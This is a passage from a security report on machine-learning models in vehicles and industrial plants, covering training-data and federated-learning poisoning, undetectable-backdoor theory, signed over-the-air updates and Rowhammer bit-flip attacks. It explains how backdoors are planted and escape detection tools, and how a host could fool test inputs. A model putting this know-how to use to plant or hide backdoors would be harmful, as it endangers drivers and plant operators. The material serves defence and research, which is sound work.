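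There is less evidence for industrial models. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) poisoned a model that detects voltage faults in a simulated power grid. With 10% or more of the training data poisoned, small changes to the readings made the model classify faults as normal operation. Its F1 on clean data fell from 0.88 to 0.84, which an operator might notice by comparing it with a clean model. The poisoned examples kept their correct labels, so checking the labels would not have exposed them.

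### Federated learning

In federated learning, vehicles or plants train a shared model without sharing their data. Each one trains a copy on its own recordings and sends the resulting weight changes to a server, which combines them, updates the model and sends it back for another round. The recordings stay private, but the server therefore cannot check them.

The simplest way to combine the changes is to average them. Suppose ten vehicles each propose a change to one weight. Nine honest vehicles send 1 and an attacker sends −50. The average is

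(9 × 1 − 50) ÷ 10 = −4.1

so one vehicle has reversed the direction of the update. The median is still 1. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 1.

A third method, Krum, compares whole sets of weight changes. For each participant's contribution, it sums the squared distances to the nearest other contributions, then uses the contribution with the smallest total. With ten participants and one assumed attacker, it counts the seven nearest. Each honest contribution scores 0, and the attacker's scores 7 × 51² = 18,207.

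These methods work well in this example because the honest vehicles all send the same value. In practice, they drive on different roads, so their values differ, and attackers can send values within the same range. Suppose seven honest vehicles send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and three attackers all send 0.7.

| Method | Honest vehicles only | With three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 0.91 |
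| Median | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping three from each end | 1.0 | 0.85 |

The false values all fall within the honest range, so a range check accepts them. The median and trimmed mean are further from 1 than the plain average, so a method designed to resist extreme values can do worse than averaging when the false values are less extreme. Krum does no better. Set to allow for three attackers, it scores each contribution by its squared distances from the five nearest others and selects the lowest score. The false values and the honest 0.8 tie for the lowest, at 0.05, while the honest 1.0 scores 0.19.

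If the attackers repeat this for 20 rounds and the honest contributions don't change, the median moves the weight by 17 instead of 20. In real training, honest vehicles would partly correct the error, because each round starts from the shifted model. *XFED* (2026) describes PoisonedFL, an attack that pushes the model in a consistent direction across rounds. Earlier attacks coordinated their changes only within each round, so their effects partly cancelled out.

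The same methods can exclude honest participants. If nine plants send 1 and a plant in an unusually hot climate honestly sends 5, the median is 1 and the hot plant's contribution has no effect on the shared model. The model may need that contribution to work there. It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether an unusual contribution comes from an attacker or an unusual site.

Small groups are a particular problem for these methods. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested them with four participants. The median of four values is the average of the middle two, and so is the trimmed mean when one value is removed from each end. The two defences therefore gave nearly identical results, and using both would add nothing. Krum worked in the tests, but its mathematical guarantee against one attacker requires at least five participants.

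*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several defences that use more information, including FLTrust, in which the server calculates its own update and judges the others against it. The server needs trustworthy data that represents every site, or it may again reject updates from unusual sites. Another method, FoolsGold, gives less weight to contributions that are suspiciously similar. It would help against three identical values, but attackers can add some variation, and honest vehicles on the same road may also send similar updates.

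Privacy protection can make these checks harder. Some systems mask each contribution so the server can recover only the total, not the individual values it would need to compute a median. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning to Optimize Integrated Flows in Cyber-Physical Data Centers*, combine encryption with integrity checks on the operating data that data centres share. Their check does not detect injected errors within a set tolerance.

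### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A company that buys a trained model often can't inspect its training data, so it has to examine the model itself. One way to do this is trigger reconstruction. Neural Cleanse, a well-known example, takes each possible answer and calculates the smallest input change that makes the model give that answer for many different images. If turning other signs into a stop sign takes at least 200 altered pixels, but turning them into an 80 km/h sign takes only 20, the 80 km/h class is suspicious.

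This works best for small patches. It can miss a trigger that is spread over the whole image and may miss a backdoor that works only some of the time. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) points out that existing attacks usually aim for the highest possible success rate. An attacker who needs to stop one car once could accept a lower rate.

Activation analysis examines the outputs of neurons inside the network. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their sign detector that became active only when the trigger was present. They knew the trigger, so they could compare signs with and without it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can look for neurons that are inactive on clean images and remove them, but some of those neurons may be needed for rare, genuine situations.

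The third approach is to retrain the model on clean data to try to remove the backdoor. This doesn't require finding the trigger, but recent results are discouraging. In one simulated setting, 5,000 steps of clean retraining reduced the success rate of Huang and colleagues' attack from 86.4% to 73.4%. The robot's success rate at its proper task also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the drop in attack success was probably due to the robot performing worse in general.

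In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor to avoid detection. They added a weak pattern to some of a trained classifier's weights and covered it with random noise. Three trigger-reconstruction methods, including Neural Cleanse, could barely distinguish the backdoored model from one with only the noise. Their average advantage over guessing was 0.12, where 0 means no advantage.

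Retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 60.8% to 21.9% on one traffic-sign model, but the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time on two models that recognize everyday objects. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by up to 8.5 percentage points. A buyer could notice such a loss only if they knew how accurate the original model was.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

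Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors will escape any practical test, even if detection tools improve. In their setting, a malicious trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

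Their first result applies to any classifier, but it assumes the defender can only test inputs and can't read the weights. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature in tiny details of the input, such as the last digit of each pixel's brightness. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its answer. Nobody without the key can forge a signature, so nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

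A sticker on a road sign, seen through a camera, is very unlikely to produce the exact pixel values that trigger this backdoor. To use it against a car, an attacker would probably have to change the digital image before it reaches the model, which message authentication can prevent.

In the second result, the defender can read all the weights and the training data, but the result covers only two simple kinds of network that start from random numbers. The trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with those numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving problems that researchers believe are intractable, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie some modern encryption.

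Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that deceive the network at least as well as the backdoor does. The key therefore gives its owner no real advantage.

Their own construction avoids this problem and works for deeper networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. Only the owner of the key can feasibly make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Even a defender with unlimited computing power would have almost no chance of telling from the weights whether the trainer had planted the backdoor.

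Choudhary and colleagues extended the theory to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. They proved that a defender can't efficiently distinguish random noise in the weights from noise that hides a backdoor, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection is hard. The guarantee is weaker than in standard cryptography. A defender with a trusted copy of the original weights would still notice that they had changed, so the result matters most when the supplier is the attacker and no trusted copy exists.

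These theorems rule out a general test that certifies any model from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors, but they don't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. They concern a trainer who can alter the model or its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors from poisoned data would probably not meet their strictest standard of undetectability, because existing statistical tests can find traces of them.

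A customer can instead require proof that the supplier carried out the training correctly. The customer also has to supply the random numbers used in training or verify how the supplier generated them, since tampering with those numbers is enough to corrupt the model. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training. This approach suits a supplier who only rents out computers better than one who designs the training method.

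### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

Their starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, meaning that it keeps only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. An attacker knows that it fails on 7 + 5. The defender never asks for 7 + 5 directly, but picks a random number, such as 30, and asks for three other sums:

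7 + 30 = 37
5 − 30 = 75 (modulo 100)
37 + 75 = 12 (modulo 100)

The attacker can't predict which sums the defender will ask for. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so the defender repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common result. After 101 repetitions, that result is wrong about 1% of the time.

The 2024 paper extends this idea to learned models. For a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at random points that look like ordinary inputs, where the model is usually right, and calculates the answer from the results. This works even against undetectable backdoors and doesn't require access to the weights.

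The calculation is possible only if the true answers follow a simple enough rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a small decision tree. The level of the water tank follows such a rule, but engineers can write that rule down themselves, so they don't need a learned model. Image recognition does need a learned model, but it has no known rule of this kind.

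## How is a model update authenticated and installed?

After developers train and test a model, they have to deliver it to thousands of vehicles or plants without anyone changing it on the way. Digital signatures are the basic protection, but an attacker can still do harm with files whose signatures are genuine.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called its hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash. Changing a single weight in a model changes about half of the bits in the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A car can therefore check a model of several gigabytes by calculating its hash and comparing it with the expected one.

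The car must also check that the expected hash came from the developer. The developer has a secret private key and a matching public key, which the manufacturer stores in the car at the factory. The developer's computer calculates a signature from the hash and the private key. The car recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check the signature.

The authentication codes described earlier for sensor messages require the sender and receiver to share a secret key. With signatures, the car holds only the public key, so someone who takes a car apart can't extract a key that signs updates for other cars.

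### Old files with valid signatures

Suppose a car runs version 14 of a pedestrian detector. Version 12 often missed pedestrians at dusk, and version 13 fixed this. The developer signed version 12 before discovering the flaw, and its signature is still valid because the file hasn't changed. In a rollback attack, an attacker who controls the car's connection sends it version 12, which the car will install if it checks only the signature.

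The Update Framework's *Security* lists other attacks that work with genuine files. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting version 14 as the latest after the developer released version 15 to fix a security flaw. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker sends the car files that were never current at the same time. For example, a new detector might require brightness values from 0 to 1, while an old preprocessing file supplies values from 0 to 255.

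Many real update systems had such weaknesses. The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* examined ten popular programs that install software on Linux and BSD computers and found that all of them had vulnerabilities attackers could exploit without stealing a key.

### Four kinds of signed file

The Update Framework is a specification that grew out of research on these flaws. It adds small files, called metadata, that describe the updates. Four roles sign these files, each with its own keys.

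| Role | What its file contains | Where its keys should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles and the number of signatures each role needs | Offline |
| Targets | The size and hash of each update file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot file | Online |

An offline key has no network connection, so a thief usually needs physical access to it. There may be several targets files, because the main one can authorise a supplier to sign for particular updates. Every metadata file has a version number and an expiry date. To look for an update, the car takes these steps:

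1. It starts from the root file it already trusts and fetches any newer ones in order. Each new root file needs enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature. It rejects the file if it has expired or has a lower version number than the last one the car accepted.
3. It downloads the snapshot file, which must match the hash in the timestamp file. It rejects the snapshot if the version number of any targets file has gone down.
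4. It downloads the targets file, which must have the version number listed in the snapshot.
5. It downloads the model, stops at the listed size, and compares the hash with the one in the targets file.

Suppose the car last accepted targets file 40, which lists version 14 of the detector. An attacker offers version 12 with its original metadata, including targets file 36. The signatures are all genuine, but the timestamp file is older than the one the car has stored, so the car stops at step 2. If the attacker has also stolen the timestamp and snapshot keys, they can get past that step, but the car then stops at step 3 because the targets file's number, 36, is lower than 40.

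Expiry dates limit freeze attacks. If each timestamp file is valid for a day, an attacker can repeat the latest one for at most a day. The attacker can still block version 15, but once the file expires, the car can warn its driver that it has lost contact with the update service.

The timestamp role has to keep signing new files even when there are no updates. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from a project that provides software-signing tools, calls this "by far the most controversial part" of the framework and considers the threat it addresses narrow. The requirement also means that no car can install an update if the signing server is down for more than a day. Making each file valid for a week would let the system tolerate a longer outage, but it would also allow a longer freeze. A freeze can do more harm to a vehicle that receives safety fixes over the air than to most computers.

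The snapshot file prevents an attacker from combining old and new files. Suppose the detector's developer and the camera's supplier each sign their own targets file. The snapshot records which versions of the two files were current together, so an attacker can't pair the new detector with the old preprocessing file without forging a snapshot.

If the targets role has a threshold of three signatures from its five keys, one stolen key isn't enough to approve a malicious model. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are independent, the chance that three or more are stolen that year is about one in 100,000. If all five keys were in the same safe, the thefts wouldn't be independent and the chance would be much higher.

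The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is online. A thief can't use it to approve a model, but can prolong a freeze until the snapshot expires. The thief can also sign a timestamp file with an enormous version number, so every later genuine one looks old. To recover, the manufacturer issues a root file with a new timestamp key, and the cars then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files.

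These protections depend on correct code. Ecosyste.ms' *Improper Validation of Integrity Check Value in go-tuf* describes an implementation of the framework whose faulty rollback checks let attackers install older software. Manufacturers should therefore test a device by offering it an old, validly signed update.

### Separate repositories for files and instructions

A car contains many electronic control units, small computers that run functions such as braking or the cameras. The manufacturer must choose compatible updates for each car, which for millions of cars requires an automated server with online keys. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems forced manufacturers to choose between customising updates on demand and limiting the damage from a break-in.

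Uptane, a standard that adapts The Update Framework to road vehicles, avoids this choice by using two repositories. The image repository holds all the updates, and people sign its metadata with offline keys. The director repository is an automated server that specifies what each car should install.

One control unit, called the primary, sends the director a signed list of the software on every unit in the car. The director compares the list with its database, chooses a compatible set of updates and signs the instructions. The primary then checks that both repositories list the same size and hash for each file before passing the files to the other units, called secondaries.

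An attacker who takes over the director can sign a new instruction to install version 12. Checking the metadata's version number doesn't detect the attack, because the metadata is new, and version 12 is a genuine file in the image repository. Uptane therefore recommends giving each update a release counter that both repositories must list. If version 12 has a lower counter than version 14, the car rejects it. The attacker can't raise the counter without the image repository's offline keys. A hardware identifier similarly prevents the director from installing a brake unit's software on a camera.

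Secondaries should also compare both repositories' metadata (full verification). Some have processors too slow for this, so the standard lets them check only the director's signature (partial verification).

| Keys the attacker has stolen | Unit with full verification | Unit with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| Director's keys | Attacker can choose among genuine files that the counter and hardware identifier allow | Attacker can install any software |
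| Image repository's keys | Attacker can block updates but not install software | The same |
| Both | Attacker can install any software | Attacker can install any software |

To exploit partial verification, the attacker must also be able to send messages on the car's internal network, because the primary always performs full verification. According to Uptane's deployment advice, a unit with partial verification has no secure way to replace a stolen key. A computer that can run a perception model should be fast enough for full verification.

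Expiry dates work only if the car knows the time. A car with a slow clock may accept expired metadata, and one with a fast clock rejects valid metadata and can't update. Uptane advises against taking the time from GPS because attackers can spoof civilian signals.

### One signature for all of a model's files

A learned model usually consists of several files, which may include a configuration file, preprocessing settings and a list of class names as well as the weights. Swapping two lines in the list of names could make a car treat pedestrians as road signs, so an attacker may not need to change the weights.

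If the developer signs each file separately, an attacker can combine files from different versions, all with valid signatures. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends signing a manifest that lists all the files and their hashes. The recipient checks the manifest's signature, recalculates the hashes and accepts the model only if they all match those in the manifest. Several processors can hash different files, or different parts of one very large file, at the same time.

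The manifest protects only the files it lists. If the car's software resizes the image before the model receives it, a change to that software won't invalidate the model's signature. The manifest usually omits the camera's calibration too, which is one reason to version the model and its sensors together.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a standard format for such signatures, called OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format puts the manifest and signature in a separate file, so it works with any type of model. Developers can sign with a company certificate, an ordinary key pair, or Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate tied to the developer's online identity, so there is no long-term key to steal.

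OpenSSF also provides a free software library for signing and checking models. The library had reached version 1.1.1 by May 2026, and the signature format is at version 1.0. The library's documentation, *Model Signing*, describes support for keys stored in dedicated security hardware.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses DashCamNet, a model for dashboard cameras, as its example. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs each model automatically during upload. The prototype also records the signature in a public log, where developers can look for signatures they didn't make.

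Both examples are catalogues for developers, so they don't show that cars or plants check these signatures before loading a model. A signature made at upload doesn't reveal changes between training and upload, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Recipients should check the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. Detecting later changes requires attestation from the running device.

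### Records of data and training

A provenance record describes how a developer made a model. It might list the hash of the training data, the training program, the starting model and the person or company that issued the record. If someone later discovers that a data set was poisoned, the manufacturer can search these records for every model trained on it.

These records are especially useful when several companies work on a model. Suppose one company trains a detector, a second compresses it for a small computer and a third packages it. Compression changes the weights, so the first company's signature no longer matches the file. With in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of software production, each company signs the hashes of the files it received and produced. If the packaging company received a different file from the one the compression company produced, their signed hashes will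 differ, and the substitution can be detected.

The Uptane community has published a design called Scudo that combines provenance records with vehicle updates. OpenSSF Model Signing has less developed support for provenance. When it launched in June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues said they hoped to later add information about training data sources and the hardware used.

### What a signature does not prove

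A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these exact files. Anyone can create a key and sign a malicious model, so the recipient also has to check who signed it.

The signature doesn't show that the training data was clean, since a developer may unknowingly sign a poisoned model. A provenance record identifies the data set, but it can't show that the images are genuine.

A signature also doesn't show that the model is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance or robustness. A developer can add a signed test score, but the recipient still has to decide whether the test was relevant and whether to believe the result.

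The signer may also have been compromised. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result. Requiring several signatures helps only if the other keyholders check the model independently before they sign. Uptane is not designed to defend against compromised build systems or malware inside a trusted package.

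### Installing the new model

Installing an update securely starts with protecting the software that checks signatures, because an attacker who can replace that software can disable the checks. Secure boot prevents this. When the computer starts, permanent code in the chip checks the signature of the first program before running it. Each program then checks the next, and the last one can check the model.

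Many devices have two storage slots so that a new model doesn't overwrite the current one. The car keeps running version 14 from slot A while the installer writes version 15 to slot B, so a power failure during the download leaves version 14 intact. At the next start, the car switches to slot B. If version 15 repeatedly fails to start, the car returns to slot A.

Two slots require twice the storage, so a smaller control unit may have to overwrite its only copy. Uptane recommends that it first save a backup elsewhere, for example on the primary. The standard also suggests installing some updates only while the car is parked.

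A correctly signed model can still behave differently on the car's computer than on the developer's, for example because their processors round numbers differently. The installer can run the model on a few hundred stored images and compare its outputs with the developer's. This should catch a mismatched preprocessing file but, like other ordinary tests, is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

The car can then run version 15 in what is often called shadow mode, where both models receive the same camera images but only version 14 influences the steering and brakes. Engineers review the cases where the models disagree. If 1,000 cars each do this for ten hours and the engineers find no dangerous errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below one per 3,300 hours, assuming that errors are independent and that the engineers would recognise one.

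Shadow mode needs enough computing power for two models, and it misses errors that both models make. It also can't fully show what would happen if version 15 were driving, because a car that brakes earlier approaches the next junction differently and its cameras record different images.

In a staged release, the manufacturer gives version 15 control in a few cars before sending it to the rest. Uptane recommends starting with vehicles reserved for testing, which is easy to arrange because the director chooses updates for each vehicle. If the new model causes a fault in one car in 1,000, a trial with 100 cars has about a 10% chance of including an affected car. With 3,000 cars, the chance is about 95%. A trial in summer may still miss a fault that appears only in snow, and a slow release delays any security fixes in the update for the remaining cars.

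Some updates change several control units at once, such as a camera unit that prepares images and a central computer that runs the detector. If only one installation succeeds, the two units may not work together. Uptane doesn't guarantee that either all the installations succeed or none do. If every unit has enough storage, the units can first confirm they are ready and then switch together, but a hardware failure during the switch can still leave them mismatched.

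### Blocking old versions while keeping a way back

Suppose version 15 of the model works well in trials but makes the car brake for shadows on the first sunny day after its release. The manufacturer wants to return to version 14, but the car's rollback protection is designed to reject older versions.

The protection is strictest when the car stores the lowest permitted version in a protected hardware counter that can only increase. Erasing the car's storage doesn't reset the counter. If the counter rises to 15 as soon as the car installs version 15, the car can no longer run the copy of version 14 in the other slot.

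One solution is to raise the counter only after version 15 has run well for some time. Until then, an attacker may be able to force the car back to version 14, which is acceptable if version 14 has no known serious flaw.

Another option is to separate the release counter from the version number. Uptane recommends raising the counter only when it is critical to prevent a rollback to an older version.

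| Version | Release counter | Can a car running version 15 install it? |
|---|---|---|
| 12, misses pedestrians at dusk | 5 | No |
| 13, corrects the flaw | 6 | Yes |
| 14 | 6 | Yes |
| 15, brakes for shadows | 6 | Already installed |

The manufacturer could also choose never to raise the counter, which would make it easy to return to any earlier version. Uptane advises against this because an attacker who controlled the director could then install version 12.

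If version 15 also closed a serious security hole, the manufacturer would have given it a counter of 7 to block version 14. To go back to version 14, the manufacturer would have to use the offline keys to give it a new counter, and reinstalling it would bring back the hole. It may be better to switch off the affected function until version 16 is ready.

### UN Regulation No. 156 and ISO 24089

UN Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020, sets requirements for vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a software update management system, which an approval authority certifies for up to three years. The system must keep records of software versions, identify which vehicles should receive an update, and check that the update is compatible with them. The manufacturer must also assess whether the update affects safety or any function covered by the vehicle's approval.

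The vehicle must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates. For over-the-air updates, it must have enough power to finish the installation and must return to the previous version or a safe state if the installation fails. The manufacturer must inform the user before and after the update. The vehicle must prevent installation while driving if that could be unsafe.

ISO 24089, published in 2023, is an engineering standard for vehicle software updates. It sets requirements for the organisation and its projects, the update servers, the vehicle, the update packages and the campaigns that deliver them. Manufacturers can use it to organise the processes that the regulation requires. Neither the standard nor the regulation prescribes a particular update system, such as Uptane.

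Both documents apply to learned models mainly as software. The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, which is broad enough to include a model's weights, but neither document sets accuracy limits or tests for a retrained model. The required safety assessment is also harder for a model than for ordinary software. An engineer who changes one rule in a braking program can often trace which functions use it, whereas retraining a pedestrian detector may change every weight and alter its behavior in situations the developers didn't intend to affect.

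## How can a running system tell that its model has been altered?

A signature check at installation covers the model file in storage. To run the model, the computer copies the model's weights into working memory, where they may stay for weeks in a plant that rarely restarts. A change to that copy doesn't affect the file or its signature.

Malware that takes over a program with access to the weights can overwrite them. Bits in memory can also flip by chance because of ageing, low voltage or radiation. An attacker can cause these errors on purpose, even without permission to write to the weights.

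### How a stored bit flips

Main memory holds each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. When a program repeatedly accesses one row, the electrical disturbance makes cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips, and later refreshes preserve the wrong value. This effect is called Rowhammer. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ROBBIN* that the vulnerable cells differ greatly even between chips of the same type.

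The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, which the computer multiplies by a scale factor. The top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The table shows a weight of 0.05 with a scale factor of 0.01.

| | Stored bits | Whole number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 00000101 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Lowest bit flipped | 00000100 | 4 | 0.04 |
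| Top bit flipped | 10000101 | −123 | −1.23 |

Most random errors hit bits that have little effect on a model's accuracy. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) cites a test in which 100 random bit flips lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Ten deliberately chosen flips, however, cut one image classifier's accuracy from about 70% to 0.18%. About 91% of the chosen flips were in the most significant bits.

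A chance error can still be serious. For *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put a small computer running an image classifier in a proton beam to study the effects of radiation in space. In one run, the classifier labelled 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 as birds, although the test set contained no birds. Results kept arriving at the normal pace, and the system log, memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. The errors continued until a scheduled reload. The experiment doesn't show whether the fault began in the memory, and the beam was far more intense than natural radiation on the ground.

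### What the 2026 attacks required

Roy and colleagues used Rowhammer to plant backdoors like those from poisoned training data, as did Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) in a follow-up study, *BridgeHammer*. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) instead presents CoarseHammer, an attack that made models useless. In all three studies, the attacker runs an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on the same computer as the model.

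| Study | Hardware | Models | Further access assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues, August | Three DDR4 memory chips | Two image classifiers | Knows the weights and can influence where they sit in memory | Backdoor works close to 90% of the time; ordinary accuracy stays above 83% |
| Wang and colleagues, November | Intel desktop processor with built-in graphics | Three image classifiers, each at two precisions | The same, and can read the model file and pause the program running the model | Backdoor works 88.9% of the time; ordinary accuracy averages 86.3% |
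| Abumandour and colleagues, November | A server | Six small vision and speech models, four language models | Knows the model's structure but not its weights | Median accuracy within 2.2 points of guessing |

The BridgeHammer models averaged 92.4% accuracy before the attack and dropped by an average of six points, which an owner who measured accuracy might notice. For one of the six configurations, the drop was only half a point.

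CoarseHammer doesn't need the weights because it exploits the few numbers that 8-bit models keep at higher precision, such as the biases, which are constants added to a layer's sums. In one image classifier, a single random bit flip among these numbers typically cut accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip among the 8-bit weights typically had no effect.

None of the studies tested vehicle or plant hardware, though Wang and colleagues plan to examine NVIDIA's Jetson, a family of small computers for robots and other machines. The required access is most plausible in a car whose central computer runs downloaded apps alongside driving functions, and much less plausible on a separate driving computer that runs only the manufacturer's signed software. In a plant, an industrial PC running programs from several suppliers is more exposed than a small controller running one program.

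The attacker must also find the vulnerable cells in each memory chip, so attacking a fleet would mean repeating that work on every car. Intruders who can already write to a controller's memory, like those in the 2026 Siemens attacks, don't need Rowhammer. For most plants, an ordinary malicious write is probably the greater risk.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A common design adds 8 bits to every 64, which can correct one flipped bit and detect two. This handles most chance errors, but three or more flips in the same 64 bits can go undetected. Abumandour and colleagues cite Rowhammer flips on such memory. Error-correcting memory also can't detect a malicious write, because the hardware calculates new check bits for whatever a program stores.

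The DDR5 memory specification now includes counters that track how often programs access each row, so that the chip can protect the neighbouring rows in time. Existing computers would need new memory to benefit.

### Hashes and checksums

The most thorough check on a model's weights recalculates a cryptographic hash of all the weights and compares it with a protected reference. Wang and colleagues added such a check just before a model's first use. It took 2.42 milliseconds for their smallest model and 206 milliseconds for a 24-megabyte model. At the latter rate, checking a one-gigabyte model would take almost nine seconds.

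A single check misses later changes, so the system has to repeat the check. Suppose a car spends 206 milliseconds on it every ten seconds, which uses about 2% of one processor core. At ten images a second, an altered model could process about 100 images before the check detects the change. If malware alters a weight for one second and then restores it, the check has about a 10% chance of reading the weight while it is wrong. Running the checks at random times stops the attacker from scheduling changes between them, but the chance of detection stays at about 10%.

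Checking the weights every time the model uses them closes most of this gap, but it requires a faster check than a cryptographic hash. Li and colleagues divide the weights into groups, add up each group, and store the bits of the sum worth 256 and 128. If the sum is 300, these bits are 1 and 0. Flipping the top bit of a small positive weight lowers the sum to 172, which changes the bits to 0 and 1. Flipping a bit worth 16 might raise the sum to 316, which leaves both bits unchanged. Two opposite flips in one group can also cancel, so the method uses a secret key to reverse the sign of some weights in the sum, making such pairs harder for an attacker to choose. On average, the method detected 96% of the flips an attacker chose.

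*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) calculates a short hash for only the most sensitive layers. Changing one weight always changes the hash, but changing several leaves it the same about once in 256 times. Hashing one to five layers was enough to detect every attack in the paper's tests, which did not include random bit flips.

Both designs rest on the assumption that attackers choose the most damaging 8-bit weights. Abumandour and colleagues argue that the CoarseHammer attack evades both designs by targeting biases and similar values instead. These take up so little memory that a designer could probably check them all on every run.

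Checking the weights also doesn't detect changes to the program that uses them. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) reports the effects of reversing each of 154,554 branching decisions in a shared mathematics library. Only 85 of the changes lowered a model's accuracy and 148 caused crashes or timeouts, but an attacker needs to find just one. The paper's defence shifts code and weights by random amounts in memory, so that bit flips planned in advance miss their targets.

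### Weights that contain their own check data

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) stores the check data inside the model. The lowest bits of weights in robust layers have little effect, so the method overwrites them with check bits for the top bits of weights in sensitive layers. A secret key scrambles the check bits and determines which weights they protect together.

Most of the image classifiers lost no more than about two percentage points of accuracy when 12% of the bits in their protected layers were wrong. But the tests assumed the layers holding the check data had no errors. Those layers can hold enough check data to cover about 48% of a model. In one test with 500 chosen bit flips, the method corrected every error in the protected tenth of a model, but errors elsewhere still reduced the model's accuracy to 1.5%.

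### Test inputs with known answers

A system can also repeat the installer's test during operation, using stored images with known outputs. This checks the weights, the program and the processor together. In the proton-beam test, inserting one known image after every ten ordinary ones would have exposed the fault within ten images and used about 9% of the classifier's running time.

Small changes are harder to find. If an altered model gives different answers on 1% of ordinary images, 100 random test images have a 37% chance of missing the change. Ordinary tests are also likely to miss a backdoor. The 2018 paper *VerIDeep* therefore proposed calculating test inputs for which the model's outputs are especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

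However, inputs that are sensitive to changes in the model may look unusual. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) argues that this sensitivity undermines the test when a dishonest company hosts the model. If the host recognises the test inputs, it can answer them with the original model and use the altered one for everything else. Malware on a car's computer could do the same with a fixed set of test images.

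Some monitors don't need known answers. *TERMon* (2026) describes one that looks for abnormal behaviour during ordinary use. With 32-bit weights, it flagged harmful alterations on 66.5% to 100% of inputs and harmless ones on about 1%, the same as its false alarm rate. The harmful alterations reduced accuracy by at least 49.6 points, so they were much cruder than the BridgeHammer backdoors.

A hardware accelerator can also test itself for permanent faults before it runs the model. In *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025), the accelerator adds up the weights in each column of its arithmetic units and compares the sums with precomputed values.

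| Check | Coverage | Delay | Cost | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | All data in that memory | Next read | One eighth more memory | Malicious writes; some multiple flips |
| Repeated full hash | All weights included in the hash | Up to the interval between checks | 206 ms for 24 megabytes | Changes undone between checks |
| Group checksums (Li and colleagues) | Mainly top bits of 8-bit weights | Same run of the model | Up to 5.3% more running time in simulation | Many low-bit flips; changes to biases |
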